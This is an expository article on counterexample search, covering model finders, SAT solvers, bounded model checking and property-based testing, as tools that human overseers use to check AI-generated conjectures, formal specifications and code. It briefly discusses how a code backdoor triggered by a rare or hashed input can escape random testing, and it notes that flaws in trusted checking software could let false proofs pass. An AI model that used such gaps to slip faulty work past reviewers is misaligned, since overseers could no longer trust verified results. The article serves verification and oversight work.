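# Counterexample search as a check on AI-generated conjectures and specifications

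## What a counterexample search can show

Counterexample search tests a general claim by looking for a specific case in which the claim fails. Mathematicians do it by hand before they commit months to a proof, and programmers do it when they try to break their own code. Software has automated much of the work. Some tools check every small case, others generate millions of inputs, and language models now propose candidate counterexamples. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) explain why the developers of Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, built such tools into it. They say that both novices and experts type in false theorems and then lose hours trying to prove them, because a proof tool normally fails on a false statement without indicating that the statement is false.

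AI systems now write conjectures, theorem statements, program specifications and code faster than people can review them. The overseer, the person who decides whether to accept the output, often cannot follow the reasoning behind it. An extreme case came on 20 November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with the prime numbers. He had found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. There was no paper, but *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

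The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to have read by the next day, when the people behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly Mathlib's version of the theorem. Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Only the vetting required mathematical judgement, and it concerned just the short statement of the hypothesis.

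### Refuting a general claim

According to the Riemann hypothesis, all of the zeta function's infinitely many non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. Long before 2026, computers had located trillions of these zeros, all of them on the line, but mathematicians still had no proof. One zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis. A single counterexample refutes any general claim, but successful cases prove one only if the number of possible cases is finite and the search covers them all.

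Most claims that an overseer has to judge can take the form "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. The negation of

∀x (H(x) → C(x))

is

∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x)),

so the attacker needs one x that makes H true and C false. An x that makes H false is worthless, whatever happens to C, because the claim covers only cases in which the hypotheses hold. This matters in practice. As Paulson and colleagues point out, when most random values falsify the hypotheses, a random search may run for a very long time without testing the conclusion at all.

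Their own example, which has no hypotheses, is the claim that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and then joining them in the original order. When a user types it in, Isabelle's tool Quickcheck runs automatically and displays a counterexample made of two one-element lists. With [1] and [2], joining and then reversing gives [2, 1], while reversing each list and then joining gives [1, 2].

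Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, presents two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the hypothesis holds but the conclusion fails, since 0 + 0 = 0. This doesn't refute Fermat's theorem, which concerns only positive whole numbers. A counterexample refutes the statement as written, but a person usually has to decide whether the idea behind it was also wrong.

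Claims about programs have the same form. H is the precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and C is the postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. A counterexample is a valid input on which the program gives a wrong output. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) makes the corresponding distinction between testing, which compares a program with its specification on finitely many inputs, and proof, which covers all inputs.

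A counterexample search requires a case that a computer can recognise as a failure. For the claim "this program halts on every input", no finite run can show that the program would have gone on forever. Refuting a claim that "some x has this property" requires showing that every x lacks it, by proof or exhaustive search. A proof can also refute a general claim. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* proposes accepting a proof of the negation as a result and treats it as equivalent to a concrete counterexample. This equivalence usually holds, but ordinary mathematical logic also permits a proof that a counterexample exists without identifying one.

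### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. A small component called the kernel does the final check. Paulson and colleagues trace this design to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system in which Robin Milner allowed only the kernel to create theorems. The procedures that search for proofs are outside the kernel, and even if they are faulty or borrowed from elsewhere, they can produce theorems only through the kernel's rules of inference.

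For an overseer, the origin of a proof therefore stops mattering. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, asks people to trust only a few thousand lines of kernel code, cross-checked by independent reimplementations, and not the AI. In the Riemann case, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that 175,187 modules passed through Lean's kernel without a rejection and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

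The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, the claim as written in the proof assistant's language, but not that this is the statement anybody intended. Lean's manual describes this limit in *Validating a Lean Proof*. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and also concluded that the kernel offers certainty at only one step, and that people have to validate everything before and after it by other means.

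Lean code can pass the checker without stating the paper's main theorem, even when nobody has made a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that it had passed the checker could easily have assumed that it did.

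### Where errors can sit

An error in an AI-written result can come from the original claim, its translation into a formal statement or specification, the code, or the trusted software underneath. The chance that a counterexample search will find the error depends on its source.

**The original claim** may be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in the ProverBench benchmark stating that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula swaps u and x. A search over small integers finds a counterexample almost at once. The values x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give u = 1, so the left side of the stated formula is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. With u and x swapped, the left side is 1, which is the zeroth power.

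Requests for software are more often ambiguous than false. In Lahiri's example, a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. No counterexample exists until someone decides which result is right. The same kind of search can still help by finding an input on which two readings give different outputs, so the user can choose between them.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues place most defects in **the translation**. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) treat an informal description as a relation R between inputs and correct outputs, and a formal specification as a second relation R′. The specification is faithful if R′ = R. That claim covers every pair of input and output, so it too can have counterexamples. They illustrate the possible errors with the task of returning the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array,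 or −1 if k does not occur.

- A specification is *too strong* if it rejects correct behaviour. One candidate for the search task accepts only positions inside the array, so it rejects the correct answer −1 when k = 24 and the array is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
- A specification is *too weak* if it accepts wrong behaviour. Another candidate accepts any position that holds k, so for k = 20 it accepts position 3, although the leftmost 20 is at position 1 (counting from zero).
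- A *faithful* specification accepts the leftmost position, or −1 when k is absent, and nothing else.
- A *vacuous* statement is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together. In an early version of the benchmark CombiBench, a hypothesis meant to make N the smallest period of some W ruled out every smaller number as a period. Zero counts as a period of anything, so the hypotheses contradicted one another and a trivial proof went through.

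Research papers use the word "sound" differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing incorrect, while Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects nothing correct. Preconditions can also cause confusion, because a stricter precondition can let more programs pass verification, while a stricter postcondition can let fewer pass. If the precondition for the search task requires a strictly increasing array, it excludes valid arrays with repeated entries. A program that returns any matching position then passes verification, since a strictly increasing array never contains more than one match, but the program may give wrong answers on the excluded arrays.

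Counterexample search is good at exposing statements that are too strong, as with the zeros in Fermat's theorem, because such statements are often false. It can't expose a true statement that is too weak, because a true statement has no counterexamples. In the standard example, from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Searching for violations of that specification fails to catch the program's error. The search has to test whether the specification is faithful to the requirement, by looking for a wrong output that the specification accepts, and this requires another source of knowledge about which outputs are wrong. Vacuous statements need a different test, which looks for any case that satisfies the hypotheses.

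**The code** is the natural target for a counterexample search. If the specification is good, each generated input fairly tests the code, and a failure usually comes with an input that a programmer can rerun. But a search detects only the kinds of failure it checks for. De Moura describes a cryptographic library that always returns the right output but whose running time varies with the bits of the secret key. A test that compares outputs would miss this. Testing also doesn't help when the tests and the code share a wrong assumption.

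**The trusted software** includes the kernel, the compiler and whatever else the result depends on. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding faults in such software, including Lean's kernel. To find these faults, it is better to attack the general claim that the kernel accepts only valid proofs than to attack the theorem itself. A counterexample to that claim is an accepted proof of something false. One advantage of testing the finished program over proving something about its source code is that the tests also exercise the compiler and the hardware.

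### Checking the statement instead of the proof

These limits matter for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Brando Miranda's essay *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026) argues that formal methods provide one such way. Models generate text faster than anyone can read it, so a person who tries to check all of it will skim and then trust it. In mathematics, a person can share the checking with a proof assistant such as Lean. For example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is beyond most people, but the statement is short. If both are written in Lean, its kernel checks the proof, and the person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem. That still requires understanding the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but together these are much smaller than the proof.

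Before tools made the idea practical, *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that a system, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", and that proofs are easy to check. A faulty checker can still accept a bad proof. The labour involved held formal methods back, and Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) noted that industrial engineers seldom used them, even for medical devices and aircraft. Since then, AI systems have taken over much of the proof-writing, and the Riemann hypothesis is an excellent example of Miranda's division of labour.

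It is also a favourable case, because the statement was short and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. Xena describes two quite different cases. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, with about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determining what the theorem means. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most intricate groups, and considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is some evidence, since a garbled statement would often be unprovable, but it does not help detect a statement that is too weak.

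People also disagree about how much of the world the method can cover. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of the testing library Hypothesis stresses the gaps between a specification, an implementation and the reality people care about, and adds that even a small AI model's weights are far too large for verification tools. The successes so far have been in mathematics and well-specified software, so they do not settle the disagreement.

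Even where the method applies, someone has to check the statement. Miranda warns in the essay that a valid proof of the wrong statement does more harm than having no proof, and a sequel, *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), concedes that no formal procedure can decide whether a statement matches what its author meant. Lahiri makes the same point about software, where the user is the only authority on a specification.

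Expert reviewers and language models can both miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, although an empty list satisfies it whatever the arrays contain. An automated test against known outputs exposed the flaw. When Agarwal and colleagues asked a language model to judge specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. Those tests came from a programming contest site and included inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. Someone specifying a new program has no such collection and has to decide case by case which outputs are right.

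## Exhaustive search of small cases with model finders and SAT solvers

Many false claims fail for very small objects, so a good first test of a formal statement is to check every case up to some size. A model finder automates this by searching for a finite structure, such as a set of three elements with an operation on them, in which all the given formulas hold. To test a claim, the user supplies its hypotheses and the negation of its conclusion, and any structure the tool finds is a counterexample. The scope is the size limit within which the search is exhaustive.

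### From a claim to a SAT problem

The claim that every commutative operation is associative is false, although addition and multiplication have both properties. An operation ⋄ is commutative if x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and associative if (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z = x ⋄ (y ⋄ z).

To refute the conjecture, a model finder first fixes a scope, which is the size of the set it will search. A one-element set allows only one operation, which is associative, so the tool moves on to a set with two elements, 0 and 1. An operation on this set is a table with four entries. The tool creates one true/false variable for every possible fact of the form a ⋄ b = c, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variables.

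Next, it writes constraints on these variables. Some ensure that the variables describe a table by requiring exactly one of "0 ⋄ 1 = 0" and "0 ⋄ 1 = 1" to be true, and likewise for the other three entries. The hypothesis becomes the constraint that 0 ⋄ 1 and 1 ⋄ 0 have the same value. The negated conclusion requires (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z and x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) to differ for at least one of the eight choices of x, y and z. Encodings usually add a few auxiliary variables to mark that choice.

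The tool then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true. One such setting has 0 ⋄ 0, 0 ⋄ 1 and 1 ⋄ 0 all equal to 1, and 1 ⋄ 1 equal to 0. The model finder translates this back into a table, which is the table for NAND, the operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND is commutative, because swapping its inputs doesn't change the output. But it is not associative, because (0 ⋄ 0) ⋄ 1 = 1 ⋄ 1 = 0, whereas 0 ⋄ (0 ⋄ 1) = 0 ⋄ 1 = 1.

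There are only 16 tables on two elements, so a person could check them all by hand. Eight are commutative, and of those only NAND and NOR are not associative. On five elements there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, but the same encoding represents the table with only 125 variables. A SAT solver avoids checking tables one at a time by working out the consequences of each variable it sets. For example, if 0 ⋄ 1 = 3, commutativity forces 1 ⋄ 0 = 3 and excludes the other four values for that entry. When a partial setting leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause and discards every table that shares it. A single contradiction may eliminate billions of tables, though the time can still grow exponentially in the worst case. If the solver establishes that no setting works, the claim has no counterexample of that size.

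Cruanes and Blanchette (2016), in *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory*, distinguish model finders that translate the problem for a SAT solver, such as the Kodkod library, from those that search the tables directly, such as Mace4. Both kinds start with the smallest sets and work upwards, so the first counterexample they find tends to be small enough for a person to read.

### Infinite types and Lean

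Most statements in a proof assistant involve infinite types, such as the natural numbers or lists of any length, which no finite table can hold. Paulson and colleagues explain that Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, uses Kodkod to look for a finite fragment of an infinite counterexample.

Cruanes and Blanchette show how this can work in Nunchaku, a tool they designed as Nitpick's successor for use with several proof assistants. Suppose someone claims that the factorial function never exceeds 100. A counterexample is a number m with m! > 100. Nunchaku restricts the function to a finite set of numbers. It doesn't fix this set in advance, but requires it to contain m and every other number used in calculating m!. For m = 5, the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is enough to calculate 5! = 120. The function's values outside this set remain unknown, but the counterexample doesn't depend on them.

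The method works because the definition computes each factorial from finitely many others. Cruanes and Blanchette call the situation hopeless for arbitrary hypotheses about infinitely many objects. For instance, if a claim assumes that f(n) < f(n + 1) for every natural number n, no finite fragment of f can confirm the assumption. Schreiner (2019) points out in *Theorem and Algorithm Checking for Courses on Logic and Formal Methods* that Nitpick may therefore miss counterexamples. Nitpick also has a mode that puts artificial bounds on such hypotheses, but it may then report spurious counterexamples.

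Nitpick is fast on claims that suit it. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used it to study logics of obligation, in which statements are true or false at "possible worlds" ranked from better to worse. Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds on an Apple M1 computer with 8 GB of memory. The countermodels printed in the paper needed at most three worlds, and every model Nitpick produced in the experiments was correct.

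Lean is harder to search because its types can depend on values. For example, "vectors of length n" can be a separate type for each n, but a model finder needs a fixed list of types with a fixed number of elements in each. Cruanes and Blanchette propose treating vectors as ordinary lists and adding the condition that the list has length n. Algebraic structures cause a related problem. In systems such as Lean, a monoid (a set with an associative operation and a neutral element) is typically a package that includes proofs of its laws. Their proposed translation drops the proofs, which are useless for model finding, and adds the laws as conditions.

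In 2016 this was only a plan, and it left out the more intricate type definitions. An overseer who receives a Lean statement can still translate it into a simpler language, run a model finder there, and check any counterexample in Lean. This is practical for a statement about finite graphs or a single operation, but when a statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions, translating it may take more work than the search.

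### Programs as SAT problems

Bounded model checking applies the same idea to code. The checker unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, which turns the program into a sequence of assignments and conditions. A 64-bit integer becomes 64 true/false variables, and each arithmetic operation becomes a logic circuit like the one a processor uses for it. The checker then adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and the SAT solver searches for a valid input that leads to a wrong result.

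A solver can find extremely rare failures. Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input x equals one particular 64-bit constant, as a deliberate backdoor might. A random input has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of matching the constant, so at a billion tests per second the expected wait is about 585 years. A solver finds the input almost at once, because the condition "x equals this constant" fixes each of the 64 variables directly. The difficulty for a solver depends on the calculation between the input and the failure. If the program instead compares the constant with a cryptographic hash of x, the solver has to reverse the hash, which cryptographers design hashes to prevent.

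The scope in this method is the number of loop iterations, and the numbers can take any value that fits in a machine word. For example, suppose a program computes the average of two unsigned 64-bit numbers as (x + y)/2, and the claim is that the average is never smaller than both numbers. If x = y = 2⁶³, the sum is 2⁶⁴, which does not fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 0, so the program returns 0. A search over numbers up to a million would miss this overflow, but a SAT solver finds it because it reasons about the addition circuit as a whole.

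A program that fails only in the hundredth iteration of a loop will pass a check that unrolls the loop ten times. Checkers can test whether ten iterations are enough by also having the solver search for a run that needs more. If it finds none, ten iterations cover every run of the program.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Alloy is a language for describing system designs, such as who may access which file or how computers agree on a leader. Its analyser also uses Kodkod. The user limits the number of objects and steps, and according to Schreiner, the analyser finds all violations of a given property within those limits. Alloy's creator, Daniel Jackson, justified this approach by appealing to the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most faulty designs have a counterexample within small limits.

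In 1996 Doron Peled published an algorithm that reduces the number of states a verification tool has to explore. Two researchers who wanted to use it in Isabelle discovered that one of the lemmas behind it was wrong. Stephen Siegel then used Alloy to find a counterexample to the correctness of the algorithm itself, as Paulson and colleagues recount. A small search can therefore catch an error in published work, but cases like this can't establish how often such searches miss an error. Measuring that requires a large set of claims whose truth is already known.

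In the Equational Theories Project, Terence Tao and more than fifty collaborators studied 4,694 algebraic laws, which are equations such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x that use a single operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, they asked whether every structure that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to all 22,028,942 questions, with the proofs and refutations checked in Lean. The implication is false for 13,855,357 of the pairs.

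The project tested the laws on every table with up to four elements, which took 165 CPU-hours. The paper's breakdown of the results by size does not add up to its total, but Le Floch, one of the participants, has since corrected the counts. His *Counting refutations by tiny magmas* (2025) traced an error to a script that had counted two nonexistent laws. His new figures matched a separate run of Mace4 on every implication, and another project member confirmed them by brute force.

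| Elements | Number of tables | Further false implications refuted | Cumulative share of the false implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12,560,783 | 90.7% |
| 3 | 19,683 | 1,035,338 | 98.1% |
| 4 | about 4.3 billion | 157,861 | 99.3% |
| 5 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ | not searched exhaustively | |

Sixteen tables, which fit on a single page, refute nine in ten of the false implications. The searches up to size 4 together refute 13,753,982 of them and miss 101,375, or 0.7%. These searches succeed partly because small tables can usually satisfy the hypotheses. According to Bolan and colleagues, 1,496 of the laws hold only in structures with a single element. Of the other 3,198, all but 62 hold in some table with two elements.

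The exceptions show how the hypothesis can fail. The law numbered E1286,

x = y ⋄ (((x ⋄ y) ⋄ x) ⋄ y),

holds in no table with two to six elements. The one-element table satisfies every law, so it can't refute anything. Any false implication that starts from E1286 therefore survives a complete search up to size 6, however obviously false it is in larger structures.

The miss rate may also be higher on conjectures from an AI system. The project took every possible pair of laws, and most of the resulting implications were claims that nobody would have proposed. A conjecture that an AI system submits for review has often survived some testing already, perhaps on the same small cases, so the easy refutations have been found before the overseer starts. Some software failures, such as the overflow above, have no small version because they depend on the size of a machine word.

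### Reaching larger structures

A table on n elements has n² entries with n possible values each, so there are n^(n²) tables. Each of the project's size-5 tables would take at least as long to test as a size-4 table, and even at the size-4 rate, an exhaustive search of size 5 would take more than a million CPU-years.

Part of this work is redundant, because relabelling the elements of a table produces another table that satisfies the same laws. The website of the Equational Theories Project counts 178,985,294 tables up to size 4 after removing relabelled copies, about one twenty-fourth of the total. In *4×4 magmas*, a discussion that Breitner (2024) started about the search, Tao suggested skipping relabelled copies, but noted that a simple way of doing this would need memory for all the tables. For size 5, using both relabelling and swapping the order of the inputs would reduce the search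 by a factor of about 240, but it would still take thousands of CPU-years.

The project also tried random tables of size 5, but they added little. Random tables satisfy very few laws, so they seldom satisfy an implication's hypothesis. Even commutativity requires ten pairs of entries to agree. In a random table on five elements, each pair agrees with probability 1/5, so only one table in 5¹⁰, or about ten million, is commutative. The laws that random tables did satisfy were mostly ones for which smaller tables had already provided counterexamples to the implications being tested.

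Structured tables worked much better, especially linear ones, in which x ⋄ y = ax + by for fixed numbers a and b. The project usually calculated modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Every expression in such a table reduces to a sum of multiples of its variables, so a program can test a law by comparing each variable's coefficients on the two sides instead of trying individual values.

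Bolan and colleagues use a linear table to show that E1286 does not imply x = x ⋄ x. They take p = 11, a = 1 and b = 7, so that x ⋄ y = x + 7y modulo 11. Working outwards through the right-hand side of E1286 gives

- (x ⋄ y) ⋄ x = 8x + 7y,
- ((x ⋄ y) ⋄ x) ⋄ y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y,
- y ⋄ (8x + 3y) = y + 56x + 21y = 56x + 22y = x.

The law therefore holds, but x ⋄ x = 8x, which differs from x when x = 1. There are about 10¹²⁶ tables on 11 elements, and only 121 of them have this linear form with the elements labelled 0 to 10. Restricting the search to primes also rules out less than it seems to, because if a linear counterexample exists over any number system with commutative multiplication, one exists modulo some prime.

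Cancellative tables, in which no row or column repeats a value, are another useful family. Only 1,410 of them have size 5, not counting relabelled copies, and according to the project's website, Mace4 can generate them all in under 20 seconds. Commutative tables, however, produced disappointingly few new refutations.

For a single implication, the user can also narrow the search by giving the solver an extra assumption, such as x = x ⋄ x. Any counterexample found this way is still valid, because it satisfies the original hypotheses as well as the extra one. Bolan and colleagues found such targeted searches more efficient than brute force for sizes 5 to 8. But an extra assumption can exclude every counterexample. The law E1485, x = (y ⋄ x) ⋄ (x ⋄ (z ⋄ y)), does not imply x = (x ⋄ x) ⋄ (x ⋄ x), but no linear table is a counterexample. The project refuted the implication with a table of 32 elements,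 built from five copies of NAND with their inputs shifted against each other.

### Counterexamples that exist only in infinite structures

A larger scope sometimes cannot help, because a false claim may hold in every finite structure. The project's law E1117 is

x = y ⋄ ((y ⋄ (x ⋄ z)) ⋄ z),

and its law E2441 is

x = (x ⋄ ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ x)) ⋄ x.

E1117 implies E2441 in every finite structure, but Bolan and colleagues give a counterexample on the integers, x ⋄ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down. This operation satisfies E1117 for all integers. For E2441, take x = 1:

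- 1 ⋄ 1 = 2 − 0 = 2,
- (1 ⋄ 1) ⋄ 1 = 2 ⋄ 1 = 4 − 0 = 4,
- 1 ⋄ 4 = 2 − 2 = 0,
- 0 ⋄ 1 = 0 − 0 = 0.

The right-hand side of E2441 is 0, although the law requires it to be 1.

The proof that no finite table can do the same uses two functions, L(u) = y ⋄ u, which multiplies by y on the left, and R(u) = u ⋄ z, which multiplies by z on the right. Under E1117, applying R, L, R and L in turn returns every x to itself. R must therefore be injective, meaning that it never sends two different elements to the same place, because the remaining steps could not then return each to its starting point. L must be surjective, meaning that it reaches every element, because L is the last step and the result can be any x.

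A function from a finite set to itself is injective exactly when it is surjective, so L and R both have inverses. If applying R, L, R, L in order returns every element to itself, then so does applying L, R, L, R, because one can cancel the first R and put it at the end. Setting y = z = x and applying these four steps to x gives x ⋄ x, then (x ⋄ x) ⋄ x, then x ⋄ ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ x), then (x ⋄ ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ x)) ⋄ x. The last expression must equal x, which is E2441.

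This argument does not apply to the integers because they are infinite. With the operation above, the function R(u) = 2u − ⌊z/2⌋ is injective, but its values are either all even or all odd. The function L(u) = 2y − ⌊u/2⌋ reaches every integer but sends 0 and 1 to the same value.

Such cases make up only 820 or 822 of the false implications between the project's laws, about 0.006%. The count is uncertain because of one implication, from E677 to E255, and its mirror image. The project refuted this implication with an infinite structure, but in December 2025 its members still did not know whether a finite counterexample exists. They suspect that one does. *The latent space of equational theories* (Berlioz and Melliès, 2026) singles out another such case. The law x = y ⋄ (x ⋄ (y ⋄ x)), nicknamed Asterix, implies the law x = (y ⋄ x) ⋄ (y ⋄ (y ⋄ x)), nicknamed Obelix, in every finite structure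 but not in every infinite one.

The same thing can happen outside algebra. Parent and Benzmüller encoded a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, made up of three plausible judgements about populations. A is a population whose members all have excellent lives. A⁺ adds some people whose lives are less good but still worth living. B has as many people as A⁺ and a slightly higher average quality of life, though a lower one than A. The judgements are that A⁺ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A⁺, and that A is better than B. When they counted a world as best if it is at least as good as every alternative, the judgements contradicted the assumption that betterness between worlds is transitive. Without that assumption, Nitpick found a model with three worlds. When they instead counted a world as best if no alternative is strictly better, the judgements contradicted transitivity only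 if the number of worlds was finite. A search limited to finite models therefore can't show that the judgements are compatible with transitivity under this second definition.

To refute a claim of this kind, one must describe an infinite structure and prove that it is a counterexample. A formula such as 2x − ⌊y/2⌋ can describe the structure. The project also used "greedy" constructions, which start from a partly filled table that already violates the conclusion. The mathematician proves that one can always fill another entry without breaking the hypothesis, adding new elements if necessary. Continuing forever gives an infinite counterexample. The project refuted the implication from E677 to E255 this way. Enumeration will not find such a counterexample, though a computer can check the proof.

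### When to choose an exhaustive search

Exhaustive search is a good first choice when small objects can satisfy the hypotheses, as they often can in claims about orderings, graphs, access rules or algebraic laws. It is especially useful when random cases almost never satisfy them. For code, a SAT solver is the better tool if a failure may depend on a rare value and the calculation leading to it is fairly simple.

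Other claims are better checked by running the code. Cruanes and Blanchette report that Nitpick excelled at debugging a formal description of how C++ programs share memory, which was a heavy combinatorial problem, but that for a formal description of a Java-like language, writing an executable version and testing it with Quickcheck made more sense. They conclude that relying on a single strategy would be a mistake. Model finders are also poorly suited to claims about real numbers or infinite objects that no finite fragment can represent.

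A search of the smallest cases often takes seconds, so it makes sense to run one before a person or an AI system attempts a proof. The user can then raise the scope until the search becomes too slow, and switch to structured families to reach larger sizes. The record should distinguish exhaustive searches from searches of structured families, because "no counterexample with up to four elements" covers every table of those sizes, whereas "no linear counterexample modulo 11" covers only 121 tables out of about 10¹²⁶.

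## Random and property-based testing

A model finder has to translate a claim into formulas. If a computer can run the claim directly on a given input, it is simpler to generate many inputs and check whether the claim fails on any of them. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced this method, called property-based testing, for Haskell programs. Programmers have since ported the QuickCheck tool to many other languages, and Isabelle and Lean both have versions of it.

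### From a property to a small counterexample

The user writes a *property*, which checks whether the claim holds for one input, and a *generator*, which produces the inputs. The tool runs the program on each generated input and evaluates the property.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty sorting program. The program takes the first element of a list, sorts the smaller and the larger elements separately, and puts the first element between them. It drops any other elements equal to the first, so it turns [7, 3, 7] into [3, 7]. A natural property to test is that the output is in increasing order, but [3, 7] satisfies it. The test catches the fault only if it also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

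The first failing input is often large and contains irrelevant details, so the tool *shrinks* it by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. Suppose the sorting program fails on [12, −5, 7, 40, 7]. The tool can delete 12, −5 and 40, and the test still fails on [7, 7]. Deleting either 7 would make the test pass, but lowering both numbers together gives [0, 0], which still fails. The programmer can then easily see that repeated elements cause the failure.

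Shrinking can produce invalid inputs. QuickCheck's default method shrinks an input based only on its type, so it may shrink the sorted list [1, 2] to [1, 0], which breaks a precondition that the list be sorted. Hypothesis, the most widely used property-based testing library for Python, instead simplifies the random choices the generator used to build the input and reruns the generator, so the smaller input still obeys the generator's rules. Shrinking can also turn an input that triggers one bug into an input that triggers a different one. David MacIver, who created Hypothesis, calls this "bug slippage" in a 2017 Hypothesis article.

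### Tools for Python, Isabelle and Lean

Hypothesis draws 100 inputs for each test by default. Most tests exercise little code. A developer of Hypothesis collected 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories in 2026, and the average test exercised about 30 lines of the user's code.

Isabelle's Quickcheck originally used only random values. Paulson and colleagues describe three later improvements by Lukas Bulwahn, which let it try all small values in order, derive a generator from the hypotheses, or leave parts of an input open until the calculation needs them.

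Lean's equivalent is Plausible. Its entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Plausible*, includes a test of the claim that two arrays of the same size are equal. The tool returns the arrays [0] and [1] and reports that both have size 1, as the hypothesis requires. According to Plausible's documentation, a counterexample comes with a proof that it refutes the claim. Plausible tries 100 examples by default and can print the inputs it discarded for violating the hypotheses. For a new type, the user has to supply code that prints, samples and shrinks its values.

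### What a run of passes shows

Suppose the property fails for a fraction p of the inputs that a generator produces. If the tool draws n inputs independently, they all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one input in a thousand therefore survives the usual 100 tests about 90% of the time.

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on p after n passes. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. If p were higher than this bound, n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 3% after 100 passes and 0.03% after 10,000.

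Only inputs that satisfy the precondition count towards n. The formula also assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to a tool that uses earlier results to choose its next input. The bound is not the probability that the claim is true, because a general claim is false even if it fails for only one input in a billion.

The value of p depends on the generator. The earlier program that averages two unsigned 64-bit numbers as (x + y)/2 goes wrong when the sum overflows. If the generator draws x and y evenly from all 64-bit numbers, about half the tests fail. If it draws them from 0 to a million, none do, and 10,000 passes would put p below 0.03%. That bound would be correct for this generator, but it would not limit how often the program fails for its users, and an attacker who can choose the input can make it fail every time.

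Few generators sample inputs uniformly. The Hypothesis changelog for 2026 mentions a list of constants, including unusual line-break characters, that the tool tries more often than it would under uniform sampling. This weighting makes common programming mistakes easier to find, but p then refers to the weighted distribution.

### Rare values and demanding preconditions

Random testing will almost never find the kind of backdoor described earlier, in which one particular 64-bit number makes the program fail. A million inputs drawn uniformly at random will include that number with probability 10⁶/2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A custom generator doesn't help unless its author already suspects the value. A generator that copies constants from the source code would find the value if it is written there, but not if the program recognises it only by its hash.

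A precondition that few random inputs satisfy is easier to deal with. Searching a sorted array, the earlier example of a task with a specification, requires sorted input. Ten distinct numbers in random order have a 1 in 10! (3,628,800) chance of being sorted, so a tool that discards unsorted lists will almost never test the program on a list of this length.

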